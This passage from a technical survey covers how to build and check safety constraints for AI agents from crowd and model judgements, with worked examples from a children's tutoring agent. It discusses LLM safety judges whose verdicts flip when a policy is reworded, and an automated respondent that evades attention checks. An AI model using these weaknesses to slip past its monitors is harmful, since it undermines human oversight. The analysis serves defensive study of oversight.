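where z stands for the person's goal. The shared part is −K if the state-action pair is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the personal part of a single step is never larger than m in either direction. Over paths of n steps, the personal totals of two paths can then differ by at most 2nm. If K is larger than 2nm, a single unsafe step outweighs any difference in goals, and everyone prefers a safe path to an unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that one reward model, learned from enough of everybody's choices, will then also rank every safe path above every unsafe one.

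That model can't just be added to the reward for a new task, because it also learns the goals of whoever supplied the most data. The agent ignores safety if the model's weight is too small, and pursues the majority's goals instead of its new task if the weight is too large. Lin and Brown therefore use the choices to learn ways of acting, which they call skills. Their system infers a code for the goal behind each person's set of choices and learns a skill for each code. For a new task, a second layer learns which skill to follow at each moment, using only the reward for that task. If none of the skills leads to unsafe actions, switching between them is also safe.

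The argument requires each skill to be nearly perfect, including in states that the agent reaches only by switching between skills. Lin and Brown tested it in six simulated environments. In one, a running robot has to stay out of certain areas whatever speed its user prefers. The table shows averages over the six, with rewards scaled so that a method with access to the true safety rule scores 1, and safety costs scaled so that an agent that ignores safety scores 1.

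| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Access to the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Equal mix of task reward and learned reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills (two versions) | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

The skills were also less affected than the mixed rewards when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. Their average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for the mixed rewards. Despite these averages, one version of the skills did worse in an environment called Reach, where its safety cost was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the mixed rewards. In a toy language task, where the agent chose between two replies to a single query, the skills cut the safety cost from 0.24 to zero but also cut the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

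Lin and Brown simulated the crowd using reward functions that all contained the same safety rule, so their experiments show that the method can recover an existing consensus, but not whether real crowds have one. When they flipped some of the choices at random to imitate mistakes, safety got worse but task reward hardly changed. Careless workers could therefore make such an agent more dangerous without making it much worse at its task, and a developer who monitored only task performance would not notice.

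### Choosing between the three

The three methods differ in how far a mistake spreads and how hard it is to deal with. If the permission predictor guesses wrongly, one person loses control of some data. A faulty rule in *AutoSpec* affects every user of the agent until somebody corrects it, but one edit fixes it for everyone. A faulty skill is the hardest to deal with because Lin and Brown's system never produces a yes-or-no answer that a person could inspect. As a result, nobody can set a threshold, refer doubtful cases to a reviewer, or find out what the system would permit except by watching it act.

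Wu and colleagues' predictor lies between the other two in this respect. The user can see and overrule each prediction, but each one is based on a list of numbers and a language model's reading of the user's history. Only *AutoSpec* produces something that a parent or a regulator could read before the agent starts work.

They also differ in whose judgements they extend. The permission predictor fills gaps in a user's own answers, so it suits only decisions that affect nobody else, as with any personal constraint.

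*AutoSpec* pools everyone's marks as if there were a single correct answer. If two people disagree about runs with the same predicates, no edit can satisfy both, and the chosen edit favours whichever view is more common in the data. Pooling is reasonable for harms such as destroyed files, but it handles contested cases poorly.

Lin and Brown's method protects people only from what everyone avoids. If most users don't mind the pushchair advertisements that distress bereaved parents, the method treats avoiding the advertisements as one group's personal goal, and the second layer can pick a skill learned from the other users. The method therefore doesn't give each affected group a veto.

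Revised rules seem the best of the three for hints in Riddle Books, because the questions are clear-cut, predicates for the diagrams already exist, and a teacher can check the result.

### When the agent should stop and ask

An agent can also leave an uncertain case to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that the action is safe, and on c, the cost of interrupting someone. Measured in units of the good that a safe action does, the options are worth:

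- acting without asking: p − (1 − p)L
- asking someone who always answers correctly: p − c
- not acting: 0

Asking is better than acting whenever the expected harm, (1 − p)L, is greater than the burden of asking, c. If L = 50 and c = 0.1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. An agent that follows this rule will ask about nearly everything, and people who have to answer questions all day stop reading them.

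If a reviewer approves every safe action and a share f of the harmful ones, asking is worth only p − (1 − p)fL − c. For an action with a 90% chance of being safe, and the same L and c as before, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.8. Asking one who approves half of the harmful actions is worth −1.7, which is better than acting without asking (−4.1) but worse than not acting. Relying on an inattentive reviewer can therefore be worse than refusing outright, although the numbers in this example are invented.

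Wu and colleagues' study gives some idea of f. The assistant requested data that the task didn't need in 5 of the 20 permission questions, and all 20 carried a warning that this might happen. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had recognised it as unnecessary. Conditions favoured careful answers, since the study took about 18 minutes and began with questions that reminded people of their privacy concerns. Users with a deadline would probably do worse. But no real data was at stake, which may have made participants more relaxed.

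A user's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention. Someone who approves 95% of requests may be pressing the button without looking, or may have an agent that asks about a lot of harmless things. To tell the difference, a developer needs requests whose correct answer is known to be "no", as in Wu and colleagues' study. A working agent could use fake gold for this. The agent would occasionally ask to do something plainly unrelated to the task, and the software would do nothing if the user approved. The developer would have to tell users about these tests in advance and keep them rare, because each one interrupts the user.

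The more direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often about actions that don't need it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. A guard with only "safe" and "unsafe" has to treat an unclear instruction in the same way as an attempt to wipe a disk. Theirs assigns a probability to each of the three answers and applies this rule:

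- If "refuse" is the most probable, refuse.
- Otherwise, execute if P(execute) ÷ (P(execute) + P(ask)) is at least τ.
- Otherwise, ask.

An operator can raise τ for hospital records and lower it for a notepad without retraining the model, but no value of τ turns a refusal into permission. Some training cases also included a short profile of the user, so the model could learn to ask a cautious person about an action that a more permissive person had approved in advance.

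Chen and colleagues measured how often a model asks when it should act, and how often it acts when it should ask. Most of the existing models they tested made few errors of one kind but many of the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked unnecessarily in under 4% of cases but went ahead in more than 57% of the cases that called for a question. *Safety Sentry* had a better combination of the two error rates than any of them, but it was the only model that had been trained on examples labelled under the same scheme. Two language models assigned the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test cases. The experiment therefore measures agreement with their view of when to ask, not whether real users would want the interruptions or read them properly.

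The person who answers doesn't have to be the user. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could block an action that may lead somewhere unfamiliar and have someone judge it later. This would suit Riddle Books. If nobody has judged a hint for a child's diagram, the tutor could show a different hint and add the unjudged hint and diagram to a queue for crowd workers. Workers finished the earlier batch of single verdicts in a little over an hour, so the answer could be ready for another child the same afternoon. Requiring three "yes" votes would cost about 26 cents per pair, and the project would pay first for the diagrams on which most children get stuck.

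A predictor is much less risky when it only decides the order of this queue, because a wrong guess then wastes a few cents but doesn't permit any action. Suppose it raised the share of safe pairs among those sent to workers from 20% to 50%. If workers approve 70% of safe pairs and 20% of harmful ones, as assumed earlier for voting, the project would find about twice as many good hints for the same money, and precision would rise from 91% to 98%. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmful pairs that the predictor ranks highly may also be more likely to fool workers. The project should also send workers some pairs at random, since otherwise it would never discover the good hints that the predictor consistently ranks last.

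## Dividing the work between people and language models

A project could send the queue of unjudged hints and diagrams to a language model instead of crowd workers. This was not a realistic choice when Mandel and colleagues ran their experiments, but models now write safety rules for agents and judge records of what agents have done. Many crowd workers also now use chatbots to answer, so a project that pays for human judgement may get a model's judgement anyway.

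### Safety rules written by a model

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system of rules for dealing with harm an agent has just done. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it and, in ordinary English, a condition to check and a remedy. For example, whenever the agent runs Python code, its language model checks whether an unprotected folder now contains a copy of a sensitive file and, if so, deletes the copy.

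People wrote one set of rules for three kinds of agent. GPT-5 wrote another set after seeing a description of each agent and its tools, three of the developers' rules, and a sample of risky tasks. Nobody corrected GPT-5's rules before the test. The percentages below cover only the tasks in which the agent caused harm.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Rules by people | Rules by GPT-5 | Harm caught by people's rules | Harm caught by GPT-5's rules |
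|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 25 | 25 | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Household | 250 | 31 | 20 | 100% | 96.0% |
| Computer use | 210 | 24 | 25 | 93.6% | 88.6% |

GPT-5's rules did well for a first draft, but for code they missed about 3.5 times the share of harm that the human-written rules missed. The gap for computer use means little because one set of rules missed three cases and the other missed five.

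The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, which matter because a rule that flagged everything would catch all the harm. Xiao and colleagues did check the human-written rules for false alarms by giving the household agent 50 harmless tasks that resembled risky ones, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork. The rules flagged none of them.

Some of GPT-5's rules were too specific. For example, a rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave doesn't cover other dangerous objects. Other rules were too abstract, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire, which doesn't identify what the agent must avoid. GPT-5 also generated impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

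These rules act after the harm, so they are not constraints in the sense used here. But after each incident, the agent's model also writes a rule that blocks similar plans in future, and this rule is a constraint. With the human-written rules detecting the incidents, the blocking rules prevented a repeat in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the agent. The test covered repeats of the same incident, so it doesn't show how many new dangers the rules would stop. The people and GPT-5 also knew from the test sets which kinds of harm to look for, which a crowd worker judging a new hint does not.

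### From hazard cases to general constraints

A rule that includes its reason may be easier to apply to new cases. *SafeMind* (2025) describes a household agent with general constraints, each pairing a prohibition with the damage it prevents. One forbids placing electronic devices near water because water can short-circuit them. A model could apply this to a phone or a toaster, even if the original hazard involved a laptop. Before the agent plans a task, software retrieves the constraints closest in meaning to the task, and a small model discards the irrelevant ones.

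*SafeMind* divides constraints into three types:

- A factual constraint sets a condition that must hold in every state, such as no hand being inside a blender while the blade spins.
- A causal constraint requires action p to come before action q, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker.
- A temporal constraint requires an action to happen between times t₁ and t₂, such as turning off a stove within two steps.

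A worker can judge a factual constraint from the current state and the proposed action. The other two types also require knowing what the agent has already done and when.

Language models wrote the hazard cases for *SafeMind*'s tests, starting from a small set of examples. Each draft contained an instruction, a description of the scene and the behaviour expected of a safe agent. People removed poor drafts and later checked the pictures that an image generator made from the descriptions. This produced 5,558 pairs of instructions and pictures. The agent with the general constraints was safer than the agents it was compared with, but it also had extra checks at several stages, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference.

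Models can revise constraints too. *AutoSpec* uses a logic search for its revisions, but in *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) a model reads records of an agent's failures and edits its instructions, safety rules, memory and tool permissions. After these edits, the share of successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%. When Qu and colleagues restored the original safety rules and kept the other changes, the share rose only to 6.4%, so rewriting the rules accounted for a small part of the improvement.

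### How well model judges agree with people

A model can also directly answer the question a crowd worker would be asked. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read complete records of agents at work and marked each one safe or unsafe. Four students with a background in AI, working in two pairs, labelled 160 records in all, with both members of a pair labelling the same records independently.

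The two students agreed on 80.0% of the records. GPT-5.4 agreed with an individual student almost as often, 78.1% of the time. But it gave a different answer on 19 (about 15%) of the 128 records where the students agreed. Some of those may be the students' mistakes. If any are the model's, a project would need to know how many are harmful actions marked safe, which an agreement rate doesn't show.

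An accuracy of 85% would not be enough for Riddle Books. If 20% of pairs are safe and a model judges 85% of both the safe and the harmful pairs correctly, it approves 17 safe pairs and 12 harmful ones out of every 100, which is a precision of 59%. Crowd workers had lower precision in most versions of the task, though they reached 87% and 73% in two small experiments with the best version. The comparison is rough because the students judged whole records of agents' work, and neither they nor GPT-5.4 judged any hints. It doesn't show whether a model would beat Mechanical Turk workers at the same questions.

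Asking several models may not help as much as asking several people. Jia and colleagues used four models as judges, and most pairs agreed on more than 85% of the records in the full experiment. The models may have agreed because they were right, or because they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. The students agreed less often, but they judged a smaller set of records, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

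### What happens when someone rewords the policy

A model judge needs a written policy, and its verdict should depend on what the policy means rather than how it is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with three kinds of rewording, which rearranged sentences, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that a rewording preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and how much risk it allowed.

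Models sometimes change their verdicts even when they get the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted this ordinary noise:

excess changes = (changes after rewording) − (changes when asked again).

They also gave each judge a strict and a lenient policy about the same dangers, which should lead to different verdicts.

| Judge | Changes when asked again | Excess changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
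|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none | 59.0% |

Some effects were larger than the averages. Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the usual noise, and rearranging sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In one case, an agent's record got an "unsafe" verdict every time under the original policy and a "safe" one after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

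GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model than the other four, changed its verdicts no more often when a case was reworded than when it was asked the same question twice. It was still inconsistent on clear cases. Of the verdicts it changed, 31% were on clear cases under a rewording that kept the meaning, compared with 18% to 43% for the other judges. Changes scattered at random would give about 30%, because half the cases in the main sample were clear and three of the five rewordings kept the meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol's inconsistency therefore seems to have little to do with how clear a case is, and a project can't assume that a clear case will get a stable answer.

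The last column is more encouraging because almost every change went from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should when a policy becomes more lenient. The judges therefore do respond to a policy's meaning, which also means that much depends on the person who writes it. Switching the whole policy from strict to lenient changed more than half of the verdicts for three of the five judges. Softening only "must not" to "should avoid" changed at most about 6% of verdicts beyond the usual noise.

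### Crowd workers who answer with chatbots

A project that hires people instead of using a language model may still receive a model's answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected chatbot use if a person copied questions and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected it in 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

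These are estimates, since Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a chatbot. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be explained by errors in the method. Both groups lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%, so the screen that Mandel and colleagues first relied on would not have excluded the chatbot users. About 41% of the people on Mechanical Turk also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or were the same person.

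Other estimates fall between those two figures. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that estimated chatbot use among crowd workers at 30% to 40% for writing tasks, and another in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used chatbots for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey of 155 researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed answers from chatbots. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

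Software can also take a survey with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that gives coherent, plausible answers and evades standard checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, found that even agents based on small, freely available models passed all the attention checks embedded in the pages of a test survey in every run.

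It is less clear how many such respondents there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that survey contamination is real, but argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses several different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that found chatbots were not yet doing so. Both research teams include people who work for Prolific or have advised it, and the company has an interest in the answer. Their view fits the findings of Xu and Malkin, who saw no sign of fully automated respondents in mid-2025, although suitable tools were not widely available then. For now, a project has more reason to worry about people who use a chatbot while they work.

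### Whether fake gold and written reasons still work

Nobody is known to have tested fake gold or one-sided explanation against chatbots, but the survey findings suggest what would happen.

Fake gold is unlikely to stop a fully automated respondent. It catches people who skim, but a model processes the whole message and would probably reject it as a hint. A model that can also read the diagrams will recognise the pair an educator had in mind and pass the real gold question too.

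The fake hint should work better against people who use chatbots only for writing. In the drone survey, 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots get this question right, so Xu and Malkin think some people pasted in a chatbot's written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Someone who presses buttons carelessly in Riddle Books will often approve the fake hint.

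Workers who use chatbots are a bigger problem for one-sided explanation, because it depends on "Yes" taking more work than "No". A worker can press "Yes" without thinking and have a chatbot invent the reason. The software checks length and reading level, but chatbot text would easily pass both checks. Suspected chatbot answers to one open question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and raters found the chatbot users' writing more polished.

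A worker who uses a chatbot still has to switch windows, copy the question and paste the answer. A project could make this harder by disabling paste. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Disabling paste might work better with one-sided explanation, because a worker who doesn't want to type can press "No", while the survey participants had to write something to finish. The real gold question removes workers who always press "No".

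Chatbots also make votes less independent. In the earlier example, workers approved 70% of safe pairs and 20% of harmful ones, and requiring three "yes" votes gave 91% precision. Suppose a chatbot is as accurate as the workers but gives the same answer to everyone who consults it. Precision stays at 91% if 8% of workers let the chatbot decide, but falls to 53% if 83.7% do, because most of the three votes are then copies of one another. Gold questions would not reveal the copying. The project would also be paying workers for answers it could get directly from the model.

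Choosing the platform carefully therefore matters more than refining the screening questions. Asking people not to use AI may also help. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they suspected none of them of doing so, though the difference from 8% could be due to chance. They also found that AI systems that operate a web browser often disclosed that they were AI when asked, and refused surveys meant for people.

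*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use leaves patterns across a person's full set of answers, so looking at a worker's answers together can show more than any single one. These patterns aren't proof, and wrongly accused workers can lose their pay and their approval record. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected a chatbot. A constraint project can do the same and leave suspicious "yes" votes out of the count. Under deny by default, a mistaken suspicion then takes a permission away from the agent without harming the worker.

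### Ways to share the work

A model can draft material for people to correct. Jia and colleagues had experts write seven test scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and GPT-5.4 expanded each set to 100 candidates. After software selected the best 60, two students reviewed a sample and found 95.9% at least acceptable in all respects. A model can therefore produce realistic cases from a few good examples. But judging whether a scenario is realistic is easier than judging whether a rule is right, and people in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve faulty rules.

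It would be better to have people correct a rule by judging specific cases. For GPT-5's rule about the metal fork, the software could ask whether the agent may microwave a spoon, a sheet of foil or a potato. If workers say no to the spoon, the rule is too narrow. They can answer these questions without reading the rule, and a model or an expert can then revise it.

People could instead judge only the cases on which models disagree. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, two model judges agreed on 63% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair of judges, so people would judge the remaining 12% to 37%. For the 54,000 pairs in Riddle Books, one worker's answer on each disputed pair would cost about $1,200 to $3,700, compared with $10,000 for all the pairs. When the policy was reworded, different judges changed their verdicts on largely different cases, so comparing judges should also reveal many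 of the verdicts that depend on the policy's wording.

The weakness is that no person checks a harmful action that both models approve. For a constraint, it makes more sense to have people check the approvals than the disagreements, since a wrong refusal seldom hurts anyone. Suppose a model judges all the pairs with the same accuracy as the workers in the earlier example. It would approve 16,200 pairs, of which 47% are safe. Requiring a worker to approve each of these too would raise the safe share to 75%, and requiring a second worker's approval would raise it to 91%. The workers' answers would cost about $4,300, compared with $14,000 for three workers and no model. These figures assume that the model and the workers make independent mistakes, so the workers must not use chatbots themselves.

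People can also set the limits and leave a model to apply them. The best evidence for this comes from the strict and lenient policies, because all five judges shifted their verdicts in the right direction when the policy changed. People would have to choose how strict the policy is overall as well as which harms it forbids, since overall strictness decides so many verdicts. They could judge a sample of real cases and then adopt the wording that leads the model to the same answers.

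The model should then judge each action under two or three wordings with the same meaning. If its judgements differ, the agent should not act until a person has reviewed the case. Weng and colleagues suggest studying whether combining judgements under several equivalent wordings makes them more stable, but they have not tested this. Using several wordings would not help with a mistake that the model makes under all of them.

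### Whether a model can consent for people

Even a perfectly accurate model might not have the authority to replace stakeholders. It could predict exactly which advertisements a bereaved mother would accept, but she would not have agreed to any of them. Someone who is asked for consent can find out what will happen, set conditions and later change their mind, and the people who asked are answerable to them, whereas a prediction gives the mother none of these protections. On this view, replacing stakeholders with a model takes away their say over the risks they bear.

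The prediction may also be too permissive, which would be convenient for a company. In the drone survey, suspected chatbot users were more comfortable than other participants with drones capturing their image in places like bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules about data. In response to an open question about how operators should treat their data, 11.1% of the suspected chatbot users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. Xu and Malkin point out that careless clicking could explain the multiple-choice answers but can't easily explain the written ones. A company that built a constraint from the chatbots' answers would allow more than people want.

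Much of this work never involved consent. Whether a hint fits a diagram is a question of fact, and a child's rights don't depend on whether a person or a model answers it. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly treat chatbot use as less of a concern in factual tasks than in studies of what people themselves think. Crowd workers were also a poor source of consent, because neither a stranger on Mechanical Turk nor a model can agree to a risk on behalf of a grieving mother.

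A project also can't ask the people affected about every action an agent takes. They can agree to a general rule and let someone else apply it, as patients do when they sign a consent form before an operation. A model could apply the rule, but only to cases the people had in mind when they agreed. A mother who has allowed advertisements for children's books has not allowed one for a book about losing a baby. If the rule doesn't clearly cover a case, the model's guess about what she would say is a reason to ask her, and the agent should not take the action until she has answered.

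## Checking the constraint before an agent relies on it

Someone has to test the finished constraint before an agent acts on it, whether people or models supplied the judgements. Gold questions identify workers who aren't paying attention, but a constraint can still permit many harmful pairs when every worker has passed the gold questions. The direct test is to have careful people judge a random sample of the constraint's decisions again.

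### Drawing and judging the sample

Mandel and colleagues carried out part of such a test. A fuller version has five steps:

1. Finish all screening, voting and merging, and save the resulting constraint so that nobody changes it during the test.
2. Draw one random sample from the pairs it permits and another from the pairs it forbids.
3. Shuffle the two samples together, and hide what the constraint decided and which version of the task each pair came from.
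4. Have two qualified people judge every pair separately, and let a third settle their disagreements.
5. Calculate precision from the permitted pairs, and use both samples to estimate recall.

In Riddle Books, the judge did not know which version of the task each answer came from, but saw only "yes" answers and so knew that a worker had approved every pair. This could make a judge too trusting or too suspicious. Mixing in forbidden pairs keeps the judge from knowing how the worker answered.

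With a single judge, the project also cannot tell how often the judge was wrong. The 87% result is based on 15 answers, so changing one verdict would make it 80% or 93%. Judging errors matter more as constraints improve. If a constraint is 98% precise and the judge gets 5% of pairs wrong, it will appear only about 93% precise. The project should therefore recheck every pair that a judge calls harmful and some of those the judge calls safe. When a question is contested, the judges should come from the group that would suffer the harm.

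The forbidden pairs are needed for recall, which Mandel and colleagues never measured. Suppose a constraint permits 5,600 of the 54,000 pairs in Riddle Books and about 4,000 of those are safe, which is roughly what one-sided explanation would produce. If judges find 10 safe pairs among 200 forbidden ones, about 5% of the 48,400 forbidden pairs are safe, or 2,420. Then

recall = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 2,420) = 62%.

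This estimate is imprecise because a small error in the 5% affects a very large number of pairs. The 95% interval for 10 out of 200 is 2.7% to 9.0%, which puts recall between 48% and 75%.

### How far to trust the published figures

Precision measured on a few answers needs an interval too. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. If a share p of n judged pairs is safe, the 95% interval is

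(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies this formula to the main Riddle Books results. The numbers of correct answers were calculated from the reported percentages, except in the first row, which uses the reported p-values.

| Experiment and version | Correct answers | Workers | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fake gold | 6 of 9 | 6 | 67% (reported as 61%) | 35% to 88% |
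| 2, fake gold | 7 of 23 | 14 | 30% | 16% to 51% |
| 4, fake gold | 24 of 98 | up to 26 | 24% | 17% to 34% |
| 2, one-sided explanation | 13 of 15 | 9 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| 3, one-sided explanation | 8 of 11 | 8 | 73% | 43% to 90% |
| 4, rules | 42 of 102 | up to 7 | 41% | 32% to 51% |

Neither paper explains the 61% in the first row. Getting 5.5 out of 9 right would give that figure, so the judge may have counted a doubtful hint as half right. The figure could also be a mistake for 67%.

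These intervals are too narrow to predict how the same design would do with new workers. The formula treats every answer as independent, but a worker who misreads one hint is likely to misread the next. In the extreme case, each worker would be either always right or always wrong, and 15 answers from nine workers would give no more information than nine answers. The interval for the 87% would then run from 54% to 97%. For the rules, with seven workers, it would run from 15% to 74%. The right intervals lie somewhere in between, and calculating them would require each worker's results.

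A project that already has a finished constraint can estimate its precision by checking a random sample of its permissions. The 102 permissions in the last row were a random sample of the 1,246 that the rules produced, so the share of them that was correct should be within about ten percentage points of the share for all 1,246. This holds however few people wrote the rules. A project can therefore learn much more by checking its own constraint than by reading about the precision of the design it copied.

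The highest published figures are probably also too high. Mandel and colleagues carried fake gold forward because it looked most promising in the first experiment, and then one-sided explanation because it did best in the second. The best result from four small samples is usually partly luck, so a repeat is likely to be lower, and both results did fall. The 73% is therefore a fairer estimate for one-sided explanation than the 87%, even though it is based on only 11 answers.

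### Why the fake gold results kept falling

Chance may explain much of the first drop in fake gold's precision. Six of nine answers were correct in the first experiment and seven of 23 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The difference between the first and fourth experiments is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01), although both calculations assume that answers are independent. The second experiment combined two rounds run at different times, so precision may have changed between them without showing in the overall 30%.

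Mandel and colleagues suspected bots because the press had reported that bots were increasing on Mechanical Turk. They had no direct evidence that bots had done their tasks. *The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) reports three surveys run on the platform between 2018 and 2020. The surveys found no evidence of a "bot epidemic", but 25% to 35% of the data was of dubious quality. People who answer carelessly or dishonestly could have done the same damage in Riddle Books.

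A test that only a human can pass may keep out a simple bot, but it won't make a person read the hint. Mandel and colleagues tightened their entry requirements and still got 24%.

Entry requirements also go out of date. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers in 2024. Researchers had long recommended hiring only people with an approval rate of at least 95%, but workers who met this requirement missed many attention checks and gave unreliable answers, just like workers hired with no requirement. "Master" workers, whom Amazon selected for good performance, almost never missed a check. They were also older, averaging 45 in the main experiment, compared with 33 and 34 in the other two groups. The age difference hardly matters for hints about apples, but a stricter entry requirement can change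 whose values the project records on a contested question.

Anyone who copies the design now will have to use a different platform, because Amazon announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). An organiser quoted in Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) said the service had been in decline and many workers had moved to rivals. No one has published results for fake gold on those rivals.

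A new project that uses fake gold should therefore measure how much the fake gold helps. The project can randomly assign some workers to do the same task without the fake question, and have judges check the "yes" answers from both groups. To notice when workers change, it can also include a few pairs that experts have already judged in every batch. These should be ordinary pairs, since workers' results on an obvious fake are weak evidence of how they handle a plausible but wrong hint.

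### What precision means when the agent acts many times

An 87% precision sounds high until the agent acts repeatedly. If each action is an independent random draw from the permitted pairs, the chance that n actions are all safe is

precisionⁿ.

If each action independently has an 87% chance of being safe, ten actions are all safe only about 25% of the time, because 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25. If each has a 98% chance, all are safe 82% of the time for ten actions but only 13% for a hundred.

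Real actions are neither independent nor random. Children get stuck on some diagrams far more often than on others, so a single bad hint for a common diagram could reach thousands of children. Precision counts each bad hint once, however many children see it.

A learning agent can make this worse because it learns by trying the hints it is allowed to show. Under one-sided explanation, these would include about 1,500 bad combinations of hint and diagram, so an agent that tried each permitted combination once would give children bad advice about 1,500 times.

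After that, the agent favours whatever scores well, which may include bad hints that still get children through the level. If the agent picks each harmful pair k times as often as each safe one, the harmful share of its actions at 87% precision is

13k ÷ (13k + 87).

This is 13% when k = 1 and 43% when k = 5. An agent could also prefer the safe pairs if harmful hints tended to leave children stuck. The constraint's precision doesn't indicate which will happen.

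Before any child sees the agent's hints, the project can run the agent on recorded diagrams, log the hints it would show, and have judges check a random sample of them. Hints the agent chooses often will appear more often in the sample, so the result reflects what children would see. A learning agent's preferences change with experience, so the project has to repeat the check after release, using the choices it makes in actual use.

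Even a perfect estimate of how often the agent does harm would leave out how bad the harm is. Suppose two tutors each show 5 bad hints in every 100. All of the first tutor's bad hints are merely irrelevant, with a harm of 1 each. One of the second tutor's teaches a false rule of arithmetic, with a harm of 50. The totals are 5 and 54, although precision is 95% for both. Judges should therefore record how serious each harm is as well as whether there is one. The average harm per action is then

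Σ u(s, a) × h(s, a),

where u is the share of the agent's actions that use the pair and h is the harm it does.

Which pairs to check also depends on how severe a mistake would be. If an office agent has 1,000 permitted pairs and 10 of them involve payments, a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of including no payments. The project should check all 10 payment pairs and sample the rest.

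### Signs that something has gone wrong

A constraint that passed its test can stop being reliable when the workers, the actions or the states change.

Trivial rules, such as "all states" and "no states", are sometimes correct, so patterns across workers and actions matter more than any single rule. A worker who gives the same trivial rule for every action is probably careless, and the project should set that worker's rules aside. If many workers give a trivial rule for the same action, the problem is more likely the action or the menus. A "no states" rule only restricts the agent, but an "all states" rule should not take effect until someone has checked unusual diagrams for exceptions.

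Workers who had to explain only their approvals said "yes" to about 10% of pairs. At that rate, a batch of 100 answers would seldom contain more than 19 approvals by chance, so a sudden rise to 20 or more would justify holding the batch back. The new hints may suit more diagrams, or the workers may have found an easy way to produce explanations. Experts can judge a sample to determine which is true. The attention checks may not reveal the difference, since Westwood's automated survey respondent passed 99.8% of the checks it faced.

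When a few workers supply most of the labels, the constraint may depend heavily on one person's answers. In the rule experiment, the seven workers accounted for an average of 178 permissions each. The project can test for this by removing one person's answers at a time and seeing how much the constraint changes. If it changes a lot, judges should check a separate sample of that person's permissions, and the project should ask other workers about the same actions.

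**New actions or changed states.** Because hints are denied by default, the tutor can't use a new one until someone has judged it. A changed state is harder to notice. Riddle Books treats two diagrams as the same state if they differ only in small ways, such as having two elements swapped. This is harmless for a hint about the total, but if an educator adds a hint that refers to "the block on the left", a worker may correctly approve it for one version of the diagram and the tutor may then show it to a child whose blocks are the other way round. Judges should see several versions of each state to catch this. When developers change how the software draws or groups diagrams, they should suspend the affected permissions until people have judged them again.

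### Setting a threshold for release

The threshold can be the same break-even point as for votes, L ÷ (L + 1), where L is the damage from a wrong permission relative to the good from a correct one. An estimate above this line isn't enough, because a small sample can give a high figure by luck. To be 95% confident when judges find no harmful pairs, the project needs a sample of at least

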